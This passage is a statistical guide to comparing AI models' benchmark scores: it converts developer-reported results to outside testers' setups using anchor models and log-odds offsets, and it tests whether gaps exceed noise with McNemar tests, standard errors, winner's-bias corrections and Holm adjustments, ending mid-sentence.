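If an outside tester has run some of a developer's models, an analyst can estimate the effect of the developer's harness and apply that estimate to models that only the developer has scored. Arithmetic on the developer's own figures can't remove this effect. A model with scores from both the developer and the tester is an anchor model, and the difference between its two scores is the offset between the two setups.

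1. Choose one outside setup, and aim to convert every score to it.
2. Find anchor models with both scores on the same benchmark version, under the same scoring rule and at the same effort level.
3. Subtract the developer's score from the outside score for each anchor.
4. Leave out each anchor in turn and predict its outside score from the others. Compare the errors with those from making no correction.
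5. If the correction helps, add the average offset to the developer-only score. Report the range of offsets along with the result.

The scoring rule in the second step is easy to overlook. On AutomationBench, the test of business chores, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 41.4%, while Artificial Analysis gives it 68.5%, a score that includes partial credit. Artificial Analysis also reports the share of workflows completed in full, which is 41.6% for Astra, 32.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Claude Opus 5. These are only 0.2, 0.7 and 1.4 points above the figures in OpenAI's table, even though Artificial Analysis used a private set of 657 tasks.

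### What the outside testers hold fixed

An offset converts a score to one tester's setup, so the analyst needs to know what that setup is and when it changed.

Epoch AI gives every model on SWE-bench Verified the same simple prompt, a command line and two file-editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Each attempt can use 2 million tokens of new input and output and 20 million of reused input. Epoch AI also blocks network access and deletes the project's later history, where a model could find the human fix. (It runs 484 of the 500 tasks.)

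The SWE-bench team's bash-only runs use a more minimal setup. Every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop whose only tool is a command line. The team fixes faults and unclear prompts but doesn't tune the setup for higher scores. Vals AI used the same harness for most of its SWE-bench runs, and acknowledges that a better one may exist for any given model.

Artificial Analysis also uses mini-SWE-agent for Terminal-Bench 4.0, the set of 66 command-line problems. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists the number of tasks and runs for each test in its index. ARC Prize gives every model the same plain interface to its games.

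| Tester | Benchmark | Change that separates old scores from new |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified | New harness and token limits in February 2026 |
| SWE-bench team | SWE-bench Verified, bash-only | Version 2 of the harness uses tool calls; version 1 read commands from the model's text |
| Artificial Analysis | Terminal-Bench | Replaced the Terminus 2 harness with mini-SWE-agent when it adopted version 4.0 |
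| ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-3 | Added a second harness in September 2026 |

Epoch AI reports that one such change, its February upgrade, raised scores significantly, so a January score is a poor anchor for a model tested in March. The newsletter The Code preserves the announcement of Artificial Analysis' switch. A benchmark's graders can also change while its tasks stay the same, as happened with Terminal-Bench 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*.

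Reasoning effort is harder to control because some coding products adjust it automatically. Epoch AI warns on its *Terminal-Bench* page that an outside tester can neither correct this nor see exactly what happened.

### Percentage points or log-odds

Let $s_i$ be the developer's score for anchor $i$, $o_i$ the outside score, and $n$ the number of anchors. The simplest method averages the differences and adds the result to the new model's developer score $s$:

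$$\hat o = s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(o_i-s_i)$$

Adding the anchors' gain to another model's score fails near the ends of the scale. If the anchors score around 50% and gain 5 points in the outside setup, a model at 98% would come out at 103%. Even when the result is possible, it may be implausible, because a model that fails only 2% of tasks has few failures left for a better harness to fix.

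The alternative is to work with odds. A score of 75% has odds of 3 to 1, meaning three successes for every failure. The log-odds of a score $p$, written as a fraction, are

$$L(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The analyst averages the offsets on this scale and converts back:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[L(o_i)-L(s_i)\bigr], \qquad \hat o = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(L(s)+\delta)}}$$

The adjusted score always lies between 0 and 100%. An offset of 0.2 raises a score of 50% by 5.0 points, 90% by 1.7 points and 98% by 0.4 points. For small offsets, the change is roughly $\delta\,p(1-p)$, which is largest at a score of 50%.

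Log-odds also have weaknesses. They are undefined at exactly 0% and 100%, and near those values a small rounding error changes them a lot. The log-odds of an average score also don't show how difficulty varies between tasks. Suppose a better harness adds 1 to the log-odds of success on every task. A model with a 50% chance on each task would rise to 73%, but a model with a 99% chance on half of the tasks and a 1% chance on the rest would rise only from an average of 50% to about 51%. The best anchors therefore have scores close to the new model's and tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

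### Four anchors on Terminal-Bench 4.0

OpenAI's launch table and Artificial Analysis have four leading models in common on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis ran each task three times.

| Model | Launch table | Artificial Analysis | Offset in points | Offset in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% | +1.2 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% | +2.6 | +0.11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% | −3.8 | −0.15 |
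| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% | −3.6 | −0.14 |

We can test the method by leaving out Opus 5 and predicting its outside score from the other three models. Their offsets average zero, which predicts 52.6%, or 3.6 points too high. Fable 5.1's offset alone predicts 48.8%, which is within 0.2 points of the real score. A single model also predicts Astra's score better than the average does. Sol's offset alone predicts 60.5%, 1.4 points too high, while the average of the other three predicts 56.3%, 2.8 points too low. The log-odds formula gives nearly the same answers because all the scores are near the middle of the scale.

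The offsets have opposite signs for the two companies, so an average across both doesn't describe either one. Using only anchors from the same developer works better here, which makes sense because a company usually tests its models the same way.

The Claude anchors can then convert Claude Mythos 5.1's score of 60.9%, which only Anthropic has published. Subtracting the average Claude offset of 3.7 points gives an estimate of 57.2%, and the log-odds formula gives 57.3%. Mythos 5.1 leads Astra by 3.0 points on the developers' figures but trails it by about 1.9 after conversion.

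That reversal is tentative because it depends on two anchors, and OpenAI may not have copied its Opus 5 figure from Anthropic. For the older Fable 5, OpenAI's table has 44.5%, while Anthropic reported 42%, according to TechSpot. Artificial Analysis also tested Fable 5.1 with a fallback model for refused requests. If refusals were more common in its runs than in Anthropic's, part of the offset comes from safeguards that Mythos 5.1 mostly lacks.

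An outside tester that uses two harnesses can isolate the harness effect, because other testers' choices don't affect the comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) also ran the OpenAI models in Codex. Astra scored 59% in mini-SWE-agent and 56% in Codex, and Sol scored 40% and 37%. Both models scored 3 points lower in Codex, or about 0.12 in log-odds, despite the 19-point gap between them, so a constant offset works very well for this pair.

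### Six anchors near the top of the scale

SWE-bench Verified has more anchors and higher scores. Agentpedia, Steel.dev and There's AI For That list developer-reported scores, and Vals AI ran the same models in mini-SWE-agent. Each prediction in the table below uses the scores of the other five Claude models.

| Model | Anthropic | Vals AI | Predicted, points | Predicted, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
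| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% | 78.3% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 77.4% | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |

The average error is 2.1 points with the first formula and 1.8 with log-odds. Without correction, Anthropic's scores have an average error of 2.5 points, so calibration helps only a little. Log-odds are much more accurate than the first formula on Fable 5, the model nearest the ceiling, but slightly less accurate on Opus 4.7.

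The offsets also change over time. The four older models lost between 2.2 and 5.6 points in the Vals AI runs, and the two newest lost nothing. Anthropic may have moved to a simpler harness, or the newer models may depend less on the harness. Either way, an analyst converting the next Claude score should rely more on recent anchors than on the average of all six.

Anchors from other companies would be worse guides. Developers reported scores between 80.0% and 80.6% for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max. Vals AI measured 75.8%, 78.8%, 76.2%, 74.2% and 68.8%, respectively. Any formula that uses only the developer's score would predict almost the same outside score for all five models, although their actual outside scores are up to 10 points apart.

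### When a harness suits some models better

Such differences can arise because a harness changes the ranking of models as well as their scores. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares developers' scores on a harder programming test with scores from the Center's own runs. The Center tested all five models below in Terminus 2, another command-line harness, and also tested the three OpenAI models in Codex.

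| Model | Developer | Codex | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | | 51.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points on the developers' figures but trails it by 6.2 in Terminus 2. Using anchors from the same company doesn't fix this mismatch. Anchoring on the two smaller OpenAI models gives a prediction of 42.2% for GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2, which is more than 8 points too low. In Codex, the same method gives 55.7%, which is 1 point too high. An outside setup close to the developer's own is therefore a better target, if one exists.

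Some of the offset may come from copied answers rather than the harness's quality. The Center for AI Safety found that models could look up existing fixes in a project's history or on GitHub, and it blocked both routes. If a developer left them open, its score would include copied answers, and part of the offset would come from removing them.

Models don't always score higher in their developer's harness. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5, three Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 to 5.2 points higher in their developers' harnesses than in Terminus 2, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.1 points lower in Google's harness (66.3% versus 74.4%). Its close relative Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most natural anchor, scored 0.4 points higher in Google's harness, so using that difference to adjust Gemini 3 Pro's score would have produced an error of 8.5 points.

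### ARC-AGI-3 and the constant offset

No constant offset works on ARC-AGI-3, even for a single model. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
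|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 3.7 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 3.7 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 4.6 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 5.4 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 4.0 |

The gap is 36 points at max effort and more than 80 at low effort. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't remove this variation. The log-odds gap of 6.7 at high effort comes mostly from scores near the ceiling, where the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% is 1.5 points but almost 2.8 in log-odds. Results within the Standard harness are also irregular, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort.

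These anchors don't support any useful conversion of GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness to a Provider Adapter score. Adding Astra's max-effort gap in points gives an estimate of 44%, adding its high-effort gap in log-odds gives 99%, and the other rows give estimates in between. The recording sheet should therefore leave Sol's adapter score blank.

OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, although Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and the other two from the Standard harness. Many outlets repeated the comparison with Sol, including TNW, which later corrected itself. Astra's lead over Sol is still very large in the Standard harness, but it is 54.9 points instead of 92.1.

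The comparison with Opus 5 also depends on effort level. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* attributes Opus 5's 30.2% to high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at that level in the Standard harness, a lead of 24.6 points. At max effort, Astra leads that same Opus 5 score by 32.5 points.

### Which harness asks the right question

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies' models because every model gets the same information through the same interface and has to select which information to keep. It also believes an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, so a model that needs special memory tools hasn't fully met the challenge.

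OpenAI argues that the Provider Adapter resembles real use of the model, and TNW notes that any developer can call the same documented features. An identical interface can also handicap models unequally, because discarding hidden reasoning after each request may hurt some more than others. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Across all runs, they were about 3.7 times faster. One plausible reason is that without the adapter, Astra had to keep working out things it had already discovered.

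OpenAI's table compares Astra's 99.9%, earned with memory tools, with the scores of models that didn't get equivalent help. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Astra's score is therefore good evidence of what it can do with memory tools, but it gives little reason to think Astra would beat a rival that had them. TNW objects that an assembled system earned the score, while OpenAI sells a model, but this objection is weak if customers can assemble the same system from the features they buy.

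The Standard harness is better for ranking models today because it alone has scores for all three. The adapter result is more informative about whether current AI can learn unfamiliar games efficiently. ARC Prize's comparison of Astra's efficiency with people's also comes from the adapter, at max effort. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score with clear labels, which will give analysts anchors from more than one model.

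### How often harnesses agree

In October, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how stable model rankings are when the harness changes. Their main data were 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 13 harnesses and 54 combinations of model and effort level.

Their statistical model explains when anchor calibration should work. It describes the log-odds of success as a sum of separate effects for the task, the model and the harness, plus interactions between them. If the harness had only a separate effect, it would shift every model's log-odds equally, and a constant offset would be right. An average offset misses the interaction between model and harness.

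They call their measure of agreement inter-scaffold reliability. With a very large number of tasks, it approaches

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the lasting differences between models, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance of the advantages that particular models get from particular harnesses. A value of 1 means that all harnesses rank the models alike. At 0.5, the harness-specific advantages vary as much as the lasting differences.

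The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers. Using an offset could therefore work well on one benchmark and badly mislead an analyst on another. However, the range of plausible values for a single benchmark is wide. For Online-Mind2Web, it runs from 0.004 to 0.577 because the leaderboard used only two harnesses there. A low value can also mean that the models were nearly equal, so even small interactions would reorder them.

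Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. The same benchmarks ranked fixed pairs of model and harness with reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore be a reliable guide to which product to use without establishing which model is better.

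Harnesses also affect which tasks a model solves. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varied more with the harness than with the model. Two setups can therefore produce the same average score despite different results on many tasks, and those differences may not cancel out for the next model.

### When developers test their rivals

A developer's rerun of a competitor's model can also serve as an anchor. It often covers the models readers want to compare, and the developer may have used the same setup for both companies' models. But the developer has an interest in the result, knows its own models better, and decides which runs to publish.

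The analyst should first check that a rerun took place. In its Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it generally takes other companies' figures from their own publications or public leaderboards, but ran some tests itself. These are three kinds of evidence, and the score table may not show which kind supports each figure.

GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 differs by about seven points depending on which run is used. OpenAI published 88.0%, while Anthropic got about 81% when it ran the model in mini-SWE-agent, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). The table compares GPT-5.5 with Fable 5 in four ways.

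| Source of both scores | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by OpenAI | 88.0% | 83.4% | +4.6 |
| Published by Anthropic | About 81% | 84.3% | About −3 |
| Leaderboard, each maker's harness | 83.4% | 83.1% | +0.3 |
| Leaderboard, Terminus 2 for both | 78.2% | 80.4% | −2.2 |

Each company's figures put its own model ahead, but the leaderboard suggests the models are much closer. OpenAI's figures for other companies' models probably didn't all come from its own reruns. Its 78.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 70.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro match the leaderboard's scores for those models in their makers' harnesses. The leaderboard gives GPT-5.5 only 83.4%, so OpenAI seems to have compared its own measurement of GPT-5.5 with outside measurements of its competitors' models.

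Anthropic's run was more consistent because it used the same harness for both models. However, Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials triggered a safety refusal and were passed to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic's 84.3% partly reflects the performance of a weaker model. Mythos 5, which ran without those safeguards, scored 88.0%.

Refusals create a similar problem when OpenAI tests Claude. OpenAI left the Fable models out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions. It also warns that its tests of other companies' models use a simpler setup than its Codex product, and that the companies' safeguards and computer tools still differ. An offset from such a rerun may reflect the access a competitor gets as a customer, so it shouldn't be applied to a version with different access.

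Mixing sources sometimes does little harm. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of 70 research tasks, OpenAI's figures for Opus 5 (30.0%), Sol (22.4%) and Fable 5 (21.4%) match those from Terminal-Bench's own runs, but its 52.6% for Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic. Vellum lists Anthropic's scores for Opus 5 (29.0%) and Fable 5 (24.7%), so the leaderboard's score is 1.0 point higher for Opus 5 and 3.3 points lower for Fable 5. If the difference for Fable 5.1 is in that range, its leaderboard score would be between 49.3% and 53.6%. Astra's 64.6% is at least 11 points higher, so it would still lead unless OpenAI's own setup added that much to its score.

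## Testing whether the remaining gap exceeds noise

Even when two scores cover the same tasks under the same rules, the gap between them may be due to chance. Sampling noise has two sources. Task noise comes from the choice of tasks, since another equally good set might have suited one model better. Run noise comes from the model, which can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much SWE-bench Verified scores vary between runs. It tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature, running each one ten times on all 500 tasks. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make the output repeatable, didn't remove the variation.

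Only run noise matters if you want to know whether a developer would get the same score again on the same tasks, and averaging over more runs reduces it. If you want to know which model is better at this kind of work, task noise matters too, and more runs don't reduce it because they don't add new tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, mentions a few cases where only the specific questions matter, such as a driving test with published questions or a famous open problem. Most readers of a launch table want to know about general ability, so the calculations below include task noise unless stated otherwise.

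### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical size of the error that noise causes. For one run of $N$ pass-or-fail tasks with score $s$, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}$$

This formula covers both sources of noise. With a reasonably large number of tasks, the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

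Devstral-2, one of the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 63.5% in their own simple harness. The formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a single run. The ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which reflects run noise alone. The squares of run noise and task noise add up to the square of the total, so task noise contributes about 1.9 points. An error bar based only on repeat runs would have been about half the right length.

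Averaging over $r$ runs of each task changes the formula to

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + q/r}{N}}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success rate across tasks and $q$ is the average run-to-run variance on a single task. Developers rarely publish either, but the two add up to $s(1-s)$, which is enough to bound the standard error. Claude Fable 5.1's 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, from 15 runs of 66 tasks, has a standard error between 1.6 points (if all tasks are equally hard for it) and 6.1 points (if it solves each task always or never). If its success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as in an example of Miller's, a third of the variance would come from the tasks and the standard error would be about 3.8 points.

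A common mistake is to treat the 990 grades as 990 separate tasks, which always gives the lowest of these values. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found that this mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct estimate was 7.3.

### Unpaired and paired gaps

If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

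But models that take the same test tend to find the same tasks hard, so much of the task noise affects both scores equally and cancels out of the gap. A paired test takes advantage of this by comparing the models task by task. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only model A solved, and $c$ the number that only model B solved. Then

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

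Tasks that both models solved, or both failed, tell us nothing about which is better. The exact McNemar test uses only the other tasks. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so the two-sided p-value (the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction) is

$$p = 2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{j}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

with a maximum of 1. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant if $p$ is below 0.05.

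System cards usually publish only totals, which give $b-c$ but not $b$ or $c$, so the analyst has to use the unpaired test, which is usually weaker. The totals still limit the $p$-value a paired test could give. If A solved $S_A$ of the $N$ tasks and B solved $S_B$, with $S_A$ the larger, then $c$ is between zero and the smaller of $N-S_A$ and $S_B$, and $b=c+S_A-S_B$. Calculating the paired test's $p$-value at the smallest and largest possible $c$ gives its lowest and highest possible values.

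### Four problems on FrontierMath Tier 4

By the counts recovered earlier, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems and Fable 5.1 solved 36. Together the models failed six times in 82 attempts. If failures were equally likely for both, Astra would have at most one of the six about 10% of the time. Doubling this to allow for a gap in either direction gives a p-value of 0.20. This is Fisher's exact test, the standard unpaired test for small counts.

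The gap is 9.8 points, and the standard-error formulas give it a standard error of 5.7 points, for a p-value of about 0.08. This p-value is too low because the approximation behind it works poorly with so few failures.

This gap would not be significant in a paired test either. Astra failed only one problem, so Fable 5.1 solved at most one problem that Astra didn't. The problems that only one of them solved therefore split 4–0 or 5–1 in Astra's favor. The table shows the same calculation for two other models.

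| Astra's rival | Problems solved | Unpaired p | Paired p if the rival also failed Astra's missed problem | Paired p if the rival solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 0.201 | 0.125 | 0.219 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.070 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Astra's lead over Opus 5 is significant in every case, and its lead over Fable 5.1 is not significant in any. Whether its lead over Sol is significant depends on whether Sol solved the one problem that Astra missed. OpenAI could settle this by publishing Sol's result on that problem.

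### A two-point gap on 500 tasks

If one model solves 400 of 500 tasks and another solves 390, the gap is 2.0 points, the unpaired standard error is 2.6 points, and the p-value is about 0.44. With scores near 80%, the gap would have to be about 5 points to be significant in an unpaired test.

The totals constrain the result of the paired test much less than they did on Tier 4. If the weaker model solved none of the tasks that the stronger one missed, the disagreements split 10–0 and $p$ is 0.002. If it solved all 100 of them, the disagreements split 110–100 and $p$ is about 0.53. The gap is significant only if the models disagree on 20 tasks or fewer.

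So few disagreements are unlikely, because even two runs of the same model often produce different results. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI web development, compared two runs of the same model under the same conditions, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. At that rate, 500 tasks would produce about 58 disagreements. With 60 disagreements, the example would split 35–25, giving a p-value of about 0.25, and a lead would have to be at least 18 tasks, or 3.6 points, to be significant.

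Wang compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results. This provides a rule of thumb when only totals are available. In the example, it gives a standard error of 1.8 points, so a gap of 2.0 could easily be noise. The rule applies to single runs of models with similar scores. It's an estimate to report next to the unpaired test, because published totals aren't enough to confirm it for a particular pair.

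A developer can detect smaller gaps by running each task more times. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues found in a power analysis that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Noise in the average score falls with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many.

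### McNemar tests in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows how a developer can report paired tests without publishing every result. One table compares how often four models avoided producing disallowed content in eight categories. An asterisk marks any change from the previous production model, GPT-5.3 Instant, that an exact paired McNemar test found significant.

Only two changes have an asterisk: the drop in the gore score from 0.867 to 0.703, and the drop in the sexual content score from 0.857 to 0.806. The hate score fell by more than the sexual content score, from 0.904 to 0.827, but has no asterisk. The number of prompts and the pattern of disagreements must therefore differ between categories, and a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone which drops were significant.

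OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but an analyst can infer it for the extremism category, where GPT-5.3 Instant scored 1.000, GPT-5.5 Instant 0.943 and an older model 0.981. Assuming one pass-or-fail answer per prompt, the smallest total that fits these scores is 53, which means that GPT-5.5 Instant failed three prompts. GPT-5.3 Instant failed none, so the disagreements split 3–0 and $p$ is 0.25. The next totals that fit are 105 and 106, where the split would be 6–0 and $p$ would be 0.03. That result would have had an asterisk, and this one doesn't, so the category almost certainly has 53 prompts. If OpenAI had published $b$ and $c$, analysts could have computed $p$ directly.

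### The SWE-bench leaderboard

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) could use paired tests in *Coding Agents Have Converged* because the SWE-bench team publishes whether each submission solved each task. They downloaded results for 254 submissions across four versions of the benchmark, without running any models. On Verified, which had 134 of these submissions, they applied the exact McNemar test to each pair of adjacent submissions in the top thirty.

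None of the 29 neighboring pairs differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. This is unsurprising, since the median gap was one task while the median number of disagreements was 61. But entries up to five places apart didn't differ significantly either. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only 164 of the 500 tasks could help rank them.

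Liu and colleagues then grouped the top thirty into tiers, starting a new tier at the first entry that differed significantly from the current tier's leader. The first tier has eight entries, which solved 382 to 396 tasks, and the second starts at 378. The first entry to differ significantly from the top entry therefore trailed it by 18 tasks, the same gap as in the example with 60 disagreements.

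They also compared repeat submissions from five pairings of a model and a harness. The gaps between each pairing's highest and lowest scores were 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 tasks. The median gap, 27 tasks or 5.4 points, is almost twice the width of the first tier. These gaps may reflect harness changes as well as run noise, because teams submitted the entries on different dates. The pairing with the widest gap scored 198, 277 and 314. Still, the median falls within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found for identical runs.

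Changing the harness had a larger effect. Among models submitted with at least two harnesses, the median spread in a model's scores across harnesses was 78 tasks, or 15.6 points, while the top thirty span 8.8 points. Teams chose their own models and harnesses, so some of this spread may reflect the teams' skill.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard can no longer rank its top entries. The evidence supports this for Verified. The same method did detect significant differences between 14 of 23 neighboring pairs on the original SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores.

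Removing the tasks that the leading systems all solve or all fail would not help distinguish systems with neighboring ranks. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that divided the top twenty, the spread grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but neighbors still did not differ significantly. They estimate that distinguishing a typical pair of leading systems would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

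### The best of six settings

These tests assume that the developer chose the setting for each score in advance. OpenAI instead publishes the maximum at any effort level, and the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average even if every setting is equally good. Suppose a developer tries $K$ equally good settings, each with run noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $r$ runs per task. If the noise roughly follows a bell curve, the expected bias is

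$$\text{bias} \approx m_K\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}$$

where $m_K$ is 0.56 for two settings, 1.16 for five, 1.27 for six and 1.54 for ten. With six settings and run noise of 1.1 to 1.5 points, which is typical for SWE-bench Verified, the published maximum would be 1.4 to 1.9 points too high. Averaging five runs at each setting would cut this to between 0.6 and 0.9 points.

The bias can be much larger on a small benchmark. A model with an 88% chance of solving each of Tier 4's 41 problems at all six effort levels would solve 36.1 problems in an average run, but the best of its six runs would average 38.5. The published score would be about 6 points too high, which is more than half of Astra's lead over Fable 5.1. This is an extreme case because it assumes that all problems are equally hard. If the model solved the same problems every time, there would be no bias. Astra's bias is unknown, but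 it can't be more than one or two problems if its usual score is 38 or 39.

Task noise matters little here because all the settings use the same tasks. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) explains that noise that shifts every candidate equally cancels out of the maximum. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) tested this with eight configurations of a small language model. The best score was too high by an average of 3.1 points when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each answered its own eight questions.

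The top score on a public leaderboard is biased upward in the same way, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this bias by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks and reranking all the entries. On SWE-bench Verified, their correction lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. To check their method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

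A developer can avoid the bias by choosing the effort level on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose repeating this kind of split many times and averaging the results. An outsider can't do this without per-task results, but can compare both models at a fixed effort level if the developers publish those scores.

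### Related tasks and repeated tests

The formulas also assume that tasks are independent. If several questions concern the same passage or software project, a model that answers one correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly, so the benchmark provides less information than its size suggests. With equal groups of $m$ tasks and a correlation of $\rho$ between tasks in the same group, the variance is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as large as it would be if the tasks were independent.

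The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects, an average of about 42 per project. If every project had the same number of tasks, a correlation of 0.02 between results on tasks from the same project would make the standard error about 35% larger. Miller found bigger effects on benchmarks with closely related questions. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

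Grouping doesn't always change the result. When Xu and colleagues kept tasks from the same project together, their correction for the leaders of SWE-bench Verified rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points. These figures differ from the 0.9 above because they come from a separate check. But underestimating noise seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a gap that appears to be two standard errors wide is only about one.

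If we tested 20 pairs of equally good models, we would expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. The Holm correction guards against this by requiring the smallest of $n$ p-values to be below $0.05/n$, the next below $0.05/(n-1)$, and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that gap and all gaps with larger p-values are treated as not significant.

OpenAI's Tier 4 row compares Astra with four models, including Claude Fable 5, which also solved 36 problems. The unpaired p-value for Opus 5 is 0.003, below the first threshold of 0.0125. The next smallest, 0.057 for Sol, is above the second threshold of 0.017, so only the lead over Opus 5 remains significant. Liu and colleagues found that 194 of the 435 pairs in the top thirty of the SWE-bench leaderboard differed significantly before the correction, but only 41 did after it. The analyst should decide which comparisons to test before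 looking at the gaps, because testing only the largest gap hides the other comparisons.

### Adding noise to an identification interval

To allow for sampling noise as well, the analyst extends both ends of the identification interval. If the interval runs from $L$ to $U$, with standard errors $SE_L$ and $SE_U$, the combined interval is

$$\left[\,L - z\,SE_L,\;\; U + z\,SE_U\,\right]$$

The economists Guido Imbens and Charles Manski worked out the right value of $z$. For 95% confidence, *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) gives their condition, which in this notation is

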